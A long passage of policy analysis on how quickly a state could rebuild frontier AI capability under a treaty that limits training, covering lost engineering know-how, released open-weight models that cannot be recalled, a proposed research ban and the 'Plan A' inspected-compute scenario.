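A state that kept its data and chips would still need people who could keep a large training run going. Engineers learn much of this skill by doing it, as nuclear weapons designers learned theirs, and a deep limit would end some of that practice by stopping the largest runs. How much time the lost practice would add to a rebuild depends partly on how much of the skill engineers have already written down or turned into software.

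### Keeping thousands of chips in step

In a large training run, each group of chips processes different examples, then all the groups combine their results, adjust the weights and begin the next step. Faster chips have to wait for the slowest, and one failure can stop the whole run. Engineers therefore save checkpoints regularly so that they can restart from the latest one.

Large training runs used to take a lot of manual work. Meta trained OPT-175B, an open imitation of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 GPUs in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines and removed the faulty ones. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates from the dates and the compute that the run was active only 52 to 59 percent of the time. Meta also published the engineers' 114-page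 logbook.

Meta had automated most of this by the time it trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. Hardware caused, or probably caused, about 78 percent of the 419 unplanned interruptions. These came every three hours on average, although that is only one per GPU every five or six years. Even so, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

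Other faults are harder to find because nothing crashes. A GPU that still works but runs slowly can slow down thousands of others, so Meta built tools that identify the most likely causes. While OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, a rare bug involving a standard function for adding numbers produced silent errors. Isolating them took extensive debugging, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

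Experience at one scale doesn't fully prepare a team for the next. At the Llama 3 run's failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, though failures may rise more slowly than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. The Llama 3 run used sixteen times as many chips but stopped only about two and a half times as often. Software may need changing too. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several.

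### Sudden rises in training error

Training error normally falls smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. It may recover within a few steps or keep climbing until the model is ruined. Meta's engineers usually responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. They had to work out which checkpoint to use, and found that they could judge from some internal signals whether a restart was likely to succeed. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but switched back when progress soon stalled.

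Later teams have had fewer of these problems. Meta did not need to intervene in the Llama 3 run to correct them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a Chinese open-weight model, reports only one spike throughout pretraining and credits a detailed monitoring system.

But spikes still trouble some teams, and lessons from one run may not apply to the next. *K2-V2* (2025) found that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. The same team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, then trained six new models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that in the runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, only 43 to 67 percent of spikes came that early. The constant learning rate is probably the reason.

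For its largest new model, the team wrote a program that checks the training error every half hour. If the error stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and goes above 1.2 at least once, the program restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. This means an engineer doesn't have to watch a graph at night. But someone had to choose the two error thresholds for this run, and they would be wrong for a run with a different normal range of error. Nothing in the program stops it from going back to the same checkpoint over and over.

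### Choosing settings and experiments

A team can't afford to try several learning rates on a model that takes months to train, so it tests small models and extrapolates. The K2-Horizon team found that the best learning rate, η, fell roughly with the square root of the number of weights the model uses for each token, N:

η ∝ 1/√N

The team trained its smallest model, which uses 0.88 billion weights per token, at a learning rate of 0.0008. The largest uses 23.6 billion, 27 times as many, so the rule gives a rate about 5.2 times lower, at 0.00015. The team used 0.00014. Anyone can now apply the published rule.

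Other choices take more judgement. The team had planned to process about 67 million tokens in each step, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3, and tested scaled-down versions of that plan on three small models. Halving the number of tokens per step cut the training error by 3 to 5 percent. On text the models had not seen, the error fell by about 1 percent for one model and 0.4 percent for another, and rose slightly for the third. The team still chose to halve the number for its largest model, though another team might reasonably have kept the original plan.

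Small trials can also mislead. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training a model with 3 billion weights, warns that promising results sometimes disappear at larger scale. Intuition can mislead too. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse. Hugging Face restarted its run after training on 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens.

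Deciding which experiments to run with the available compute is probably the hardest of these skills to write down. Even the best teams get it wrong. The Information reported that OpenAI built a model code-named Arrakis to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, then dropped it in mid-2023 because it was less efficient than expected.

### What training logs leave out

Published accounts have become much more complete since OPT. K2-Horizon comes with the logs of 58 training runs, 380 checkpoints, 17 code repositories and most of the training data. The logs include stretches of training that the team later discarded. In the first phase of the largest run, 69 percent of the spikes occurred in these stretches, so a record of only the training that led to the finished model would have omitted most of them.

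Courses now teach some of this material. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) is a lecture for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. It covers lessons from runs on the laboratory's machines, including how to make a run restart automatically.

The reasons behind decisions are much harder to recover. Zhang and colleagues explain that papers usually omit changes made mid-run, probably because nobody can test them properly without using far more compute. OPT's engineers could record that a run recovered after they changed a setting, but they often could not know whether the change caused the recovery. Hugging Face similarly complains that research papers show what worked and make every decision look obvious in hindsight.

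Even so, a training run leaves a better record than a weapons factory, because its code is an exact specification that a computer can run. Zhang and colleagues call their code the final authority on many details that their paper leaves out. The most advanced companies publish far less than these open projects, but a state that left an agreement might be able to use the companies' private logs and code if it had kept them.

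### How quickly active teams copy each other

Replication gives a rough measure of the barrier, because a team that copies a rival's system has to work out whatever the rival kept secret. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The academics knew the broad outline of the design, but DeepMind did not publish the details until the day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 about 90 percent.

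RoseTTAFold shows that capable researchers can fill in missing ideas quickly. It is poor evidence about the engineering needed for large training runs, because it took only four weeks to train on 64 GPUs.

Reasoning models are a closer comparison. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024, and several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Ho has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic managed it in about two weeks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each period on a set of benchmarks. For reasoning, this took 8.5 months. For agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

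The rivals also knew that the goal was achievable, and a state restoring an old model would have the same advantage. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, called this knowledge "a huge cheat code", as quoted in Okemwa's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*.

But these teams were all active when they started, with working clusters, tested software and colleagues who had recently trained a model. Cloutier and colleagues note that every major laboratory was already publishing research related to reasoning models by mid-2024, so OpenAI's rivals already had relevant work to build on. Some could also train on the leader's outputs. These cases are therefore weak evidence about a team that has been idle for ten years. No such team exists yet, because GPT-3 came out only in 2020.

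### How many people the work needs

Estimates of how many people matter range from two to about 5,000, mostly because they refer to different jobs:

| Group or task | Estimated number of people | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model like Llama 3 today | 2 or 3 | Hugging Face |
| Training GPT-4 again | 5 to 10 | Alex Paino of OpenAI |
| People one research head would trust with a frontier model's compute budget | Fewer than 150 | David Luan of Amazon |
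| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Scher and colleagues |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Scher and colleagues |

The other figures are judgements by people in the field, but the last is based on a rough count. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3, and made an allowance for companies that publish no list.

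The two lowest figures are for repeating a known run, and they assume a lot of existing work. Paino, who led part of the GPT-4.5 pretraining effort, pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a GPT-4-calibre model, with a much smaller team by reusing a lot of software from the GPT-4.5 research programme. Without it, five to ten people would have had far more to do. The larger figures are a better guide to surpassing the frontier, which requires new methods and probably larger clusters.

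A state could therefore lose most of its experts and still have enough to restore an old model. Suppose it starts with 50 people of the kind Luan had in mind, and 15 percent leave the field each year without being replaced (both figures are illustrative). It would have 22 left after five years and 10 left after ten years. By Paino's estimate, 10 would be just enough to restore the old model, provided they still had the old software and remembered how to use it, but they would be a very small group for surpassing the old frontier.

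People who change jobs don't forget everything at once, and an open programme could hire them back. Rehiring them would be harder for a covert project, since other states might notice the recruitment, as Barnett points out. The MIRI draft suggests interviewing former AI researchers and tracking where they work. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

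### How the know-how might erode

No published study measures how fast a team loses the ability to train large models after it stops. Scher and colleagues tried to count the key people but don't give figures for how many leave the field. Hugging Face comes closest, describing training as learning by doing and expecting a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains every year. This suggests that idle teams would fall behind active ones, but it doesn't show that they would lose skills they already had.

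Changing hardware could make old experience less useful even if no staff left. When the Korean company Upstage trained its Solar Open model on 60 machines with Nvidia's new B200 chips, essential software did not yet fully support the chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that throughput, apparently measured per chip, fell by 22 percent when the team expanded from 16 machines to 60, and that the team had to make repeated adjustments to recover the loss. New clusters also tend to contain more faulty parts. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) lists this as one reason a Spanish project's training runs were interrupted. Staff had to resubmit the job by hand after each interruption.

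AI chips usually last only a few years, so the hardware could change several times during a long agreement. The MIRI draft would slow these changes because it also bans research into more efficient AI chips. As a side effect, old training software and the habits of the people who wrote it would stay useful for longer.

Engineers could also keep practising on permitted runs. OPT-175B took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the MIRI draft's cap. One of the K2-Horizon models has 36 billion weights but uses only 4.7 billion per token. At six FLOP per token for each of those weights, pretraining it on 22 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft would allow both runs with the inspectors' approval, but not the run for the largest K2-Horizon model, which took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

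A run at the cap would take 1,024 H100s about four weeks at 40 percent utilisation. At the failure rate Meta reported for jobs of that size, the run would be interrupted about 86 times, giving the team plenty of practice at recovering from failures. On 100,000 chips, the same run would take seven hours, so engineers would get little experience of keeping a very large cluster synchronised for months. Serving existing models to users would maintain many of the skills needed to operate a data centre, but separate copies of a model don't have to be synchronised. The draft would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips so that a cluster could run models but not train them.

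The time a complete newcomer needs to prepare is a rough upper limit on the delay that lost know-how could cause. Hugging Face says that dozens of contributors spent a year on BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, building its software and dataset and pretraining it. If a state that had lost its skills also needed a year to prepare, instead of the 120 days in the earlier example, it would be delayed by 245 days. That is more than the 145 days that better methods could save the example's open programme, but far less than the four years they could save a covert project with 10,000 chips.

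The BLOOM comparison could be wrong in either direction. Today's newcomers have much better public software and guides, but a frontier model takes about a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3-sized models did and needs far more post-training. A state that had kept its code and a few experienced people, and trained models up to the cap, would also be well ahead of a newcomer. So restoring an old model seems more likely to be delayed by months than by several years. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and it is weaker for a limit that banned nearly all training for a generation.

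### Whether coding agents can carry the know-how

A stored coding agent wouldn't retire or lose its skills while the limits lasted. It could also read thousands of pages of old logs much faster than a new engineer, and help write software for chips that its training data doesn't cover. Agents are already well suited to routine work such as watching training runs for problems.

It is more doubtful that an AI agent could catch silent errors or choose the right experiments. An agent that had learned from published accounts would have the same gaps as those accounts, unless its developer had also trained it on private logs or given it access to them. METR also found that AI alone still fell short on the most important parts of training, and a team that had forgotten how to train large models might not notice an agent's mistakes.

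The most useful test would be to give current AI agents and a few thousand chips to engineers who had never trained a large model, and measure how long they took to repeat a known run. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Agents are a good reason to expect a shorter delay from lost skill, but until such results exist there is no sound basis for a numerical estimate.

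## Why published research and released models cannot be recalled

A team that had never trained a large model could still start from published work. Papers describe the methods, public code implements them, and anyone can download the weights of the best open models. An agreement can ban new training runs, but it can't make this material secret again. Every state therefore keeps a minimum level of capability and knowledge, whatever agreements it has signed.

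For models, the minimum is easy to define. If c(m) measures the capability of a model m, then

F(t) = the largest c(m) among all models whose weights anyone has published by year t

New releases can raise F, and it cannot fall as long as someone keeps a copy of the best model. A state that wants to restore a capability at or below F only needs to download a model and find the chips to run it, without any training.

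Grok 4, the model in the earlier calculations, is already roughly at this minimum. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published six and a half months later, scores 148.2. The difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 1/86 of its speculative figure for Grok 4. A state that wanted Grok 4's general level of ability back would therefore not need the 145-day training run, although Grok 4 may still be better at particular tasks.

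### What happens after a release

A company that offers a model only through its own website can block a customer, add a safeguard for everyone or switch the model off. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that once the company publishes the weights, people can run and adapt the model outside its service. The company can still delete its download page or put stricter terms on its next model, but it has no control over copies on other people's machines.

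Those copies soon stop looking like the original. A joint report from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, began as Kimi K2.5. Every modified version is another set of weights that someone could train further.

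Other companies also run open models for paying customers. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that many users set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough, so old models stay in use long after better ones appear.

Safeguards built into a released model can also be removed. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Z.ai's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites an American developer's finding that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from public security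 fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users, at about $1,000 per attack.

Barnett rates the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He is slightly more hopeful when a developer has shared the weights with only a few people, because authorities might stop the weights from spreading further. Even then, they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

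A worldwide ban might still cut off most people's access to a model if the main hosting sites removed it, since few people keep their own copy of a file as large as Kimi K3's. But a government that might one day leave the agreement needs only one copy, which it could download before the ban took effect.

### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI found in May that the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That gap is eight points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

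A state starting from open models could need more than four months to close a four-month lag, because the leading companies made that progress with both better methods and much more compute. The ECI uses the same approach as the benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues built. In a rough conversion between the two, based on the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, eight points correspond to about six to eight times as much training compute with unchanged methods. Making up that difference through better methods alone would take 20 to 23 months at g = 3, and 9 to 11 months at g = 10.

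Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests with secret questions. One analysis covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight at least partly private. For each score on each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 matched 4.3 months later. The lag was four to six months on recent public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

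The most likely explanation is that public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. This would happen if developers of open models tune more to the benchmarks or do less to keep leaked questions out of the training data. Lambert also thinks public benchmarks are easier to overfit. He estimates the lag at about six months and expects it to stay between six and nine.

Private tests may exaggerate the lag, though. Testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have helped closed models reach high scores sooner. Epoch AI, by contrast, compares overall scores on a scale that includes both public and private tests. The two results therefore contradict each other less than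 they seem to.

How far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, trails American models depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath.

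Newer measurements also vary by subject and model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares cyberattack skills, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to reach the scores of earlier frontier models.

| Date | Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, average | About 3 months |
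| May 2026 | Epoch AI, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry, GLM-5.3 on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

These comparisons measure different things, so they don't form a steady trend. Most of them show a lag of three to seven months, and eight to ten months is plausible for work that public tests measure poorly.

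All of these estimates compare an open model with the closed models that had already matched it, so they give little evidence of how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. scaling01 extended past trends and estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 launch. Companies may also hold models that nobody outside the company has tested. A state with access to those weights would start well above the public minimum.

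In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, a government could use hardware that no inspector would notice to run a model as capable as the best ones from a year earlier.

### What papers and downloads leave out

Publishing a model's weights permanently makes its capabilities public, but only part of the knowledge used to build it. People with the weights can learn the network's design, because nobody could run the model without it, but they can't learn which data the developer chose, which experiments failed or how the team fixed training runs that went wrong.

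Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that a standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some public projects share much more. The K2-Horizon team and a Swiss consortium both released training data and code along with their weights. But Lambert still sees a general lack of frontier-quality recipes for post-training. A state could therefore download a model only months behind the frontier and still lack complete instructions for making another.

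The leading companies also disclose less about their models than they used to. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, training compute and data. If other companies do the same, published knowledge will fall further behind what their staff know.

But companies haven't stopped publishing. Lambert describes Chinese laboratories that openly build on each other's innovations, and Barnett notes that frontier companies still publish research on distributed training, which means training one model across several clusters. This research poses a particular problem for a training cap, because a covert project could use it to combine clusters that are each too small to attract attention.

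A published method is even harder to withdraw than a set of weights. The Chinchilla correction can be stated in one sentence, and thousands of engineers know it. Inspectors could in principle control the chips that a banned model needs, but they can't make engineers forget a method. Applying a method does take people with the right skills, so its value could fall as they leave the field.

### How China and the United States treat public models

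In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft excludes technology already public through open releases or academic papers, but covers technology that companies haven't released. Companies would have to register before exporting anything on the list, including exports already under way. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also excludes access through programming interfaces, so foreign customers could still use Chinese models online.

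The draft controls exempt models that are already public. According to Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, the core technology of a large model otherwise falls under the controls if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size limit, but their open versions are exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds it and is not exempt, because Baidu never published its weights.

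The exemption fits the view that nobody can recall a released model, though China's commerce ministry gives a different reason. Its spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the exemption is meant to support international exchange. New open releases would also get automatic licences, almost as soon as a company applied. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and openly released models, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Under the draft, Beijing could block future releases, but it plans to allow them for now.

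The two American committees were more worried about the Chinese models already in use. They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, and found that American businesses commonly use Chinese open models and that much of this use is hard to track.

The House Homeland Security Committee says that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and that tracing modified versions is far harder than finding equipment. Some coverage overstates what the committees said about removal. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But in the foreword, those estimates describe earlier foreign technology such as Huawei's network equipment, which the chairmen fear AI will resemble.

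Either figure describes how long American companies would take to stop using the models. Even if they all stopped, the weights would still be available elsewhere, and an American agency could keep a copy. A long and costly removal is therefore evidence that companies depend on a model, which is a separate problem from the survival of its weights.

Congress has mostly looked for substitutes for Chinese open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The committees also want an American alternative. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it. If the United States produces better open models, it will reduce its dependence on China but raise F for every country.

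### What an agreement could still control

Governments have far more control over future releases than past ones. Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

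Companies can make the same choice. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through a programming interface. Anthropic did not give the general public any access to Mythos Preview. Very few developers can train an open model close to the frontier, so stopping them from releasing another would be much easier than finding every copy of one already released.

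Every open release before an agreement permanently raises the level of capability from which any government could start. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models have gained about 14 ECI points a year and Z.ai's about 16. For comparison, 16 points separate GPT-5 from Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If states took another year to agree and open models kept improving at these rates, every government could start with a model about 14 to 16 points better than today's best open ones.

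Releases also have to stop almost everywhere, because every member of the agreement could download a better model if one outside country published it or a thief posted its weights. Even permitted models could raise F, because better methods would let developers train and publish stronger models under the same cap.

If releases did stop, F would stay where it was. A state that left the agreement could match F at once, but it would gain no lead because every other state could do the same. To gain a lead, it would need unpublished weights, or the chips, data and skilled people to train a better model.

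## How proposed agreements deal with falling training costs

Even if states stopped open releases, researchers could keep finding ways to train a given model with less compute. In the formula for reconstitution time, a training run takes C/K, the compute a model needs divided by the useful speed of a state's chips. An agreement can therefore try to stop C from falling, or it can control K. Three designs combine these measures differently:

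| Design | Compute a banned model needs (C) | Speed of the available chips (K) | What the design assumes about algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: training cap and research ban | Stays nearly constant if the ban works | Roughly constant | Laws and surveillance can almost stop it |
| Plan A: more chips under inspection | Falls slowly, through published methods | Grows about 10,000-fold in ten years, nearly all in inspected data centres | Regulators can slow it, and new methods do little for a project with few chips |
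| Limits on chip supply | Keeps falling | Constant or shrinking | A shortage of chips slows it |

### Banning research into cheaper training

The MIRI draft combines its training cap with a research ban because, as Barnett (2025) concluded, a cap alone is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they expect that without restrictions, home computers would become powerful enough to train dangerous models, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor home computers.

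The ban covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods for training across many small sites, or for evading the cap
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The ban could also cover other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

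An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was broader, restricting any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using AI and all research into AI other than machine learning. The newer wording allows more harmless work, but it may also allow small improvements that add up. The records in the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time by less than 5 percent each on average, so few would count as dramatic on their own.

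To enforce the ban, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track their jobs and place auditors inside former AI companies. The earlier version would also have tracked researchers' whereabouts. States would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Monitoring seems manageable for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

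Inspectors would also check the code used in permitted training runs, where an unapproved technique would be evidence of banned research. They would test the resulting models to see whether the same compute was producing more capable AI. If it was, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could block a lasting reduction while C kept falling.

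Lower thresholds would also be harder to enforce. To offset two years of progress at g = 3, states would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100s, which is already hard to police, to about two.

The ban would have to work very well to last for decades, as intended. Grok 4 took 500 times the compute the cap allows. To keep a capability that needs that much compute out of legal reach for 30 years without lowering the cap, states would have to hold g to about 1.23.

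### Objections to a research ban

A ban on publishing and teaching conflicts with free speech. Scher and colleagues point to an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled whether the restriction was constitutional. A similar ban on AI methods would affect far more people and much more civilian work.

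Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to assess AI risks and companies' safety claims, as a member of the AI Futures Project pointed out in the online discussion of Plan A.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This supports having an agreement, but it doesn't show that states could enforce a research ban without such abuse.

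Verification is probably the harder problem. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. A state that wanted to cheat would also control the agency that polices its researchers.

Even mutual inspection could create a risk. One participant in the Plan A discussion considered a regime in which American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories but published nothing. If researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little compute, only these two governments, the ones best able to exploit it, would learn of it, and either could use it in secret.

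### Adding chips under inspection

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, allows AI to advance under supervision. In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together until it reaches the level of top human experts, where they pause. Most of the progress comes from adding chips, while regulators hold back changes in training methods.

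Companies would also have to publish their research, a rule the project calls total research transparency. Outsiders could see their training code, network designs and experimental results, but not the weights. The rule is partly meant to discourage research into better methods, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can copy at once.

A METR employee argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that publication would also help with enforcement, because outside experts could check whether a company was following the rules and notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. The employee acknowledges that the rule would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China.

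The AI Futures Project prefers progress through chips because a covert project can copy a published method but not a data centre. In one branch of the scenario, China cheats and its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and AI research and development uses about half of them.

A project of that size could easily restore a model from 2025. With 500,000 H100s, the earlier example's 145-day run would take 29 days. The forecast of more than a decade is for surpassing the frontier, which requires years of experiments as well as a final training run. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, puts the time to a decisive advantage at "north of a decade".

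A commenter asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since the scenario's pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The project behind the scenario replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have far less of it.

In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the Plan A team said that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* list of questions for further research estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would be about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for a thirtyfold shortage, work that would have taken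 those laboratories a year would take the covert project about 14 years, or between 6 and 22 across the interval.

This rough calculation supports the forecast of more than a decade, but the size of the covert project is uncertain. The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving the United States clear evidence. The team's median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. If the thirtyfold shortage describes the 500,000-chip project, a project with 1.5 million chips would have only a tenfold shortage and would need about six years to do the same year of work.

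### Whether publication helps a covert project

The calculation also leaves out help from published methods. If C fell threefold a year, better methods would make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips in about three years. At g = 1.3, this would take 13 years. Plan A can therefore still work with some algorithmic progress, but its forecast for a covert project depends on that progress being slow.

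Publication alone probably can't slow progress enough. Critics note that a company could still profit from being first, and that academics are used to working for recognition rather than secret advantages. According to one participant in the discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

Another participant doubted that regulators could manage it. In their scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that seems to make its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the method also makes the model more capable, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it acts, rivals have copied the method. The participant thought that this kind of regulation could at most halve the rate of progress. That would reduce a g of 3 to about 1.7, and better methods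 would then make up for the thirtyfold shortage in about six years.

Plan A would be safer if most new methods were scale-dependent, since a covert project would have too few chips to benefit from them. The AI Futures Project lists how to encourage research into such methods as an open question. It also asks how much a limit on large experiments would slow progress, and suggests that states may need to limit total compute if regulating algorithms doesn't work.

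A sudden discovery that needed little compute would be much more dangerous, because Plan A would require its publication unless regulators made an exception. The team considers such a discovery unlikely, since researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without producing one that works. It also argues that a slowdown would not increase the effort spent looking for one. That is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but it weakens the longer the agreement lasts.

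### What the added chips could do if the deal failed

The AI Futures Project thinks the agreement is much more likely to fail than a covert project is to succeed. In a comment on Mowshowitz's survey, a team member put the chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or weaken significantly by then at about 50 percent.

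Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Davidson reads the scenario as having total compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal failed, a state could turn this compute to AI research. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that assumption, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

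Training runs would become shorter too. If the example state's stock of 100,000 chips grew 10,000-fold along with the world total, its 145-day run would in theory take about 20 minutes, even if methods did not improve.

Banned methods would add to the danger because companies in the scenario publish their discoveries before regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could therefore apply years of banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try.

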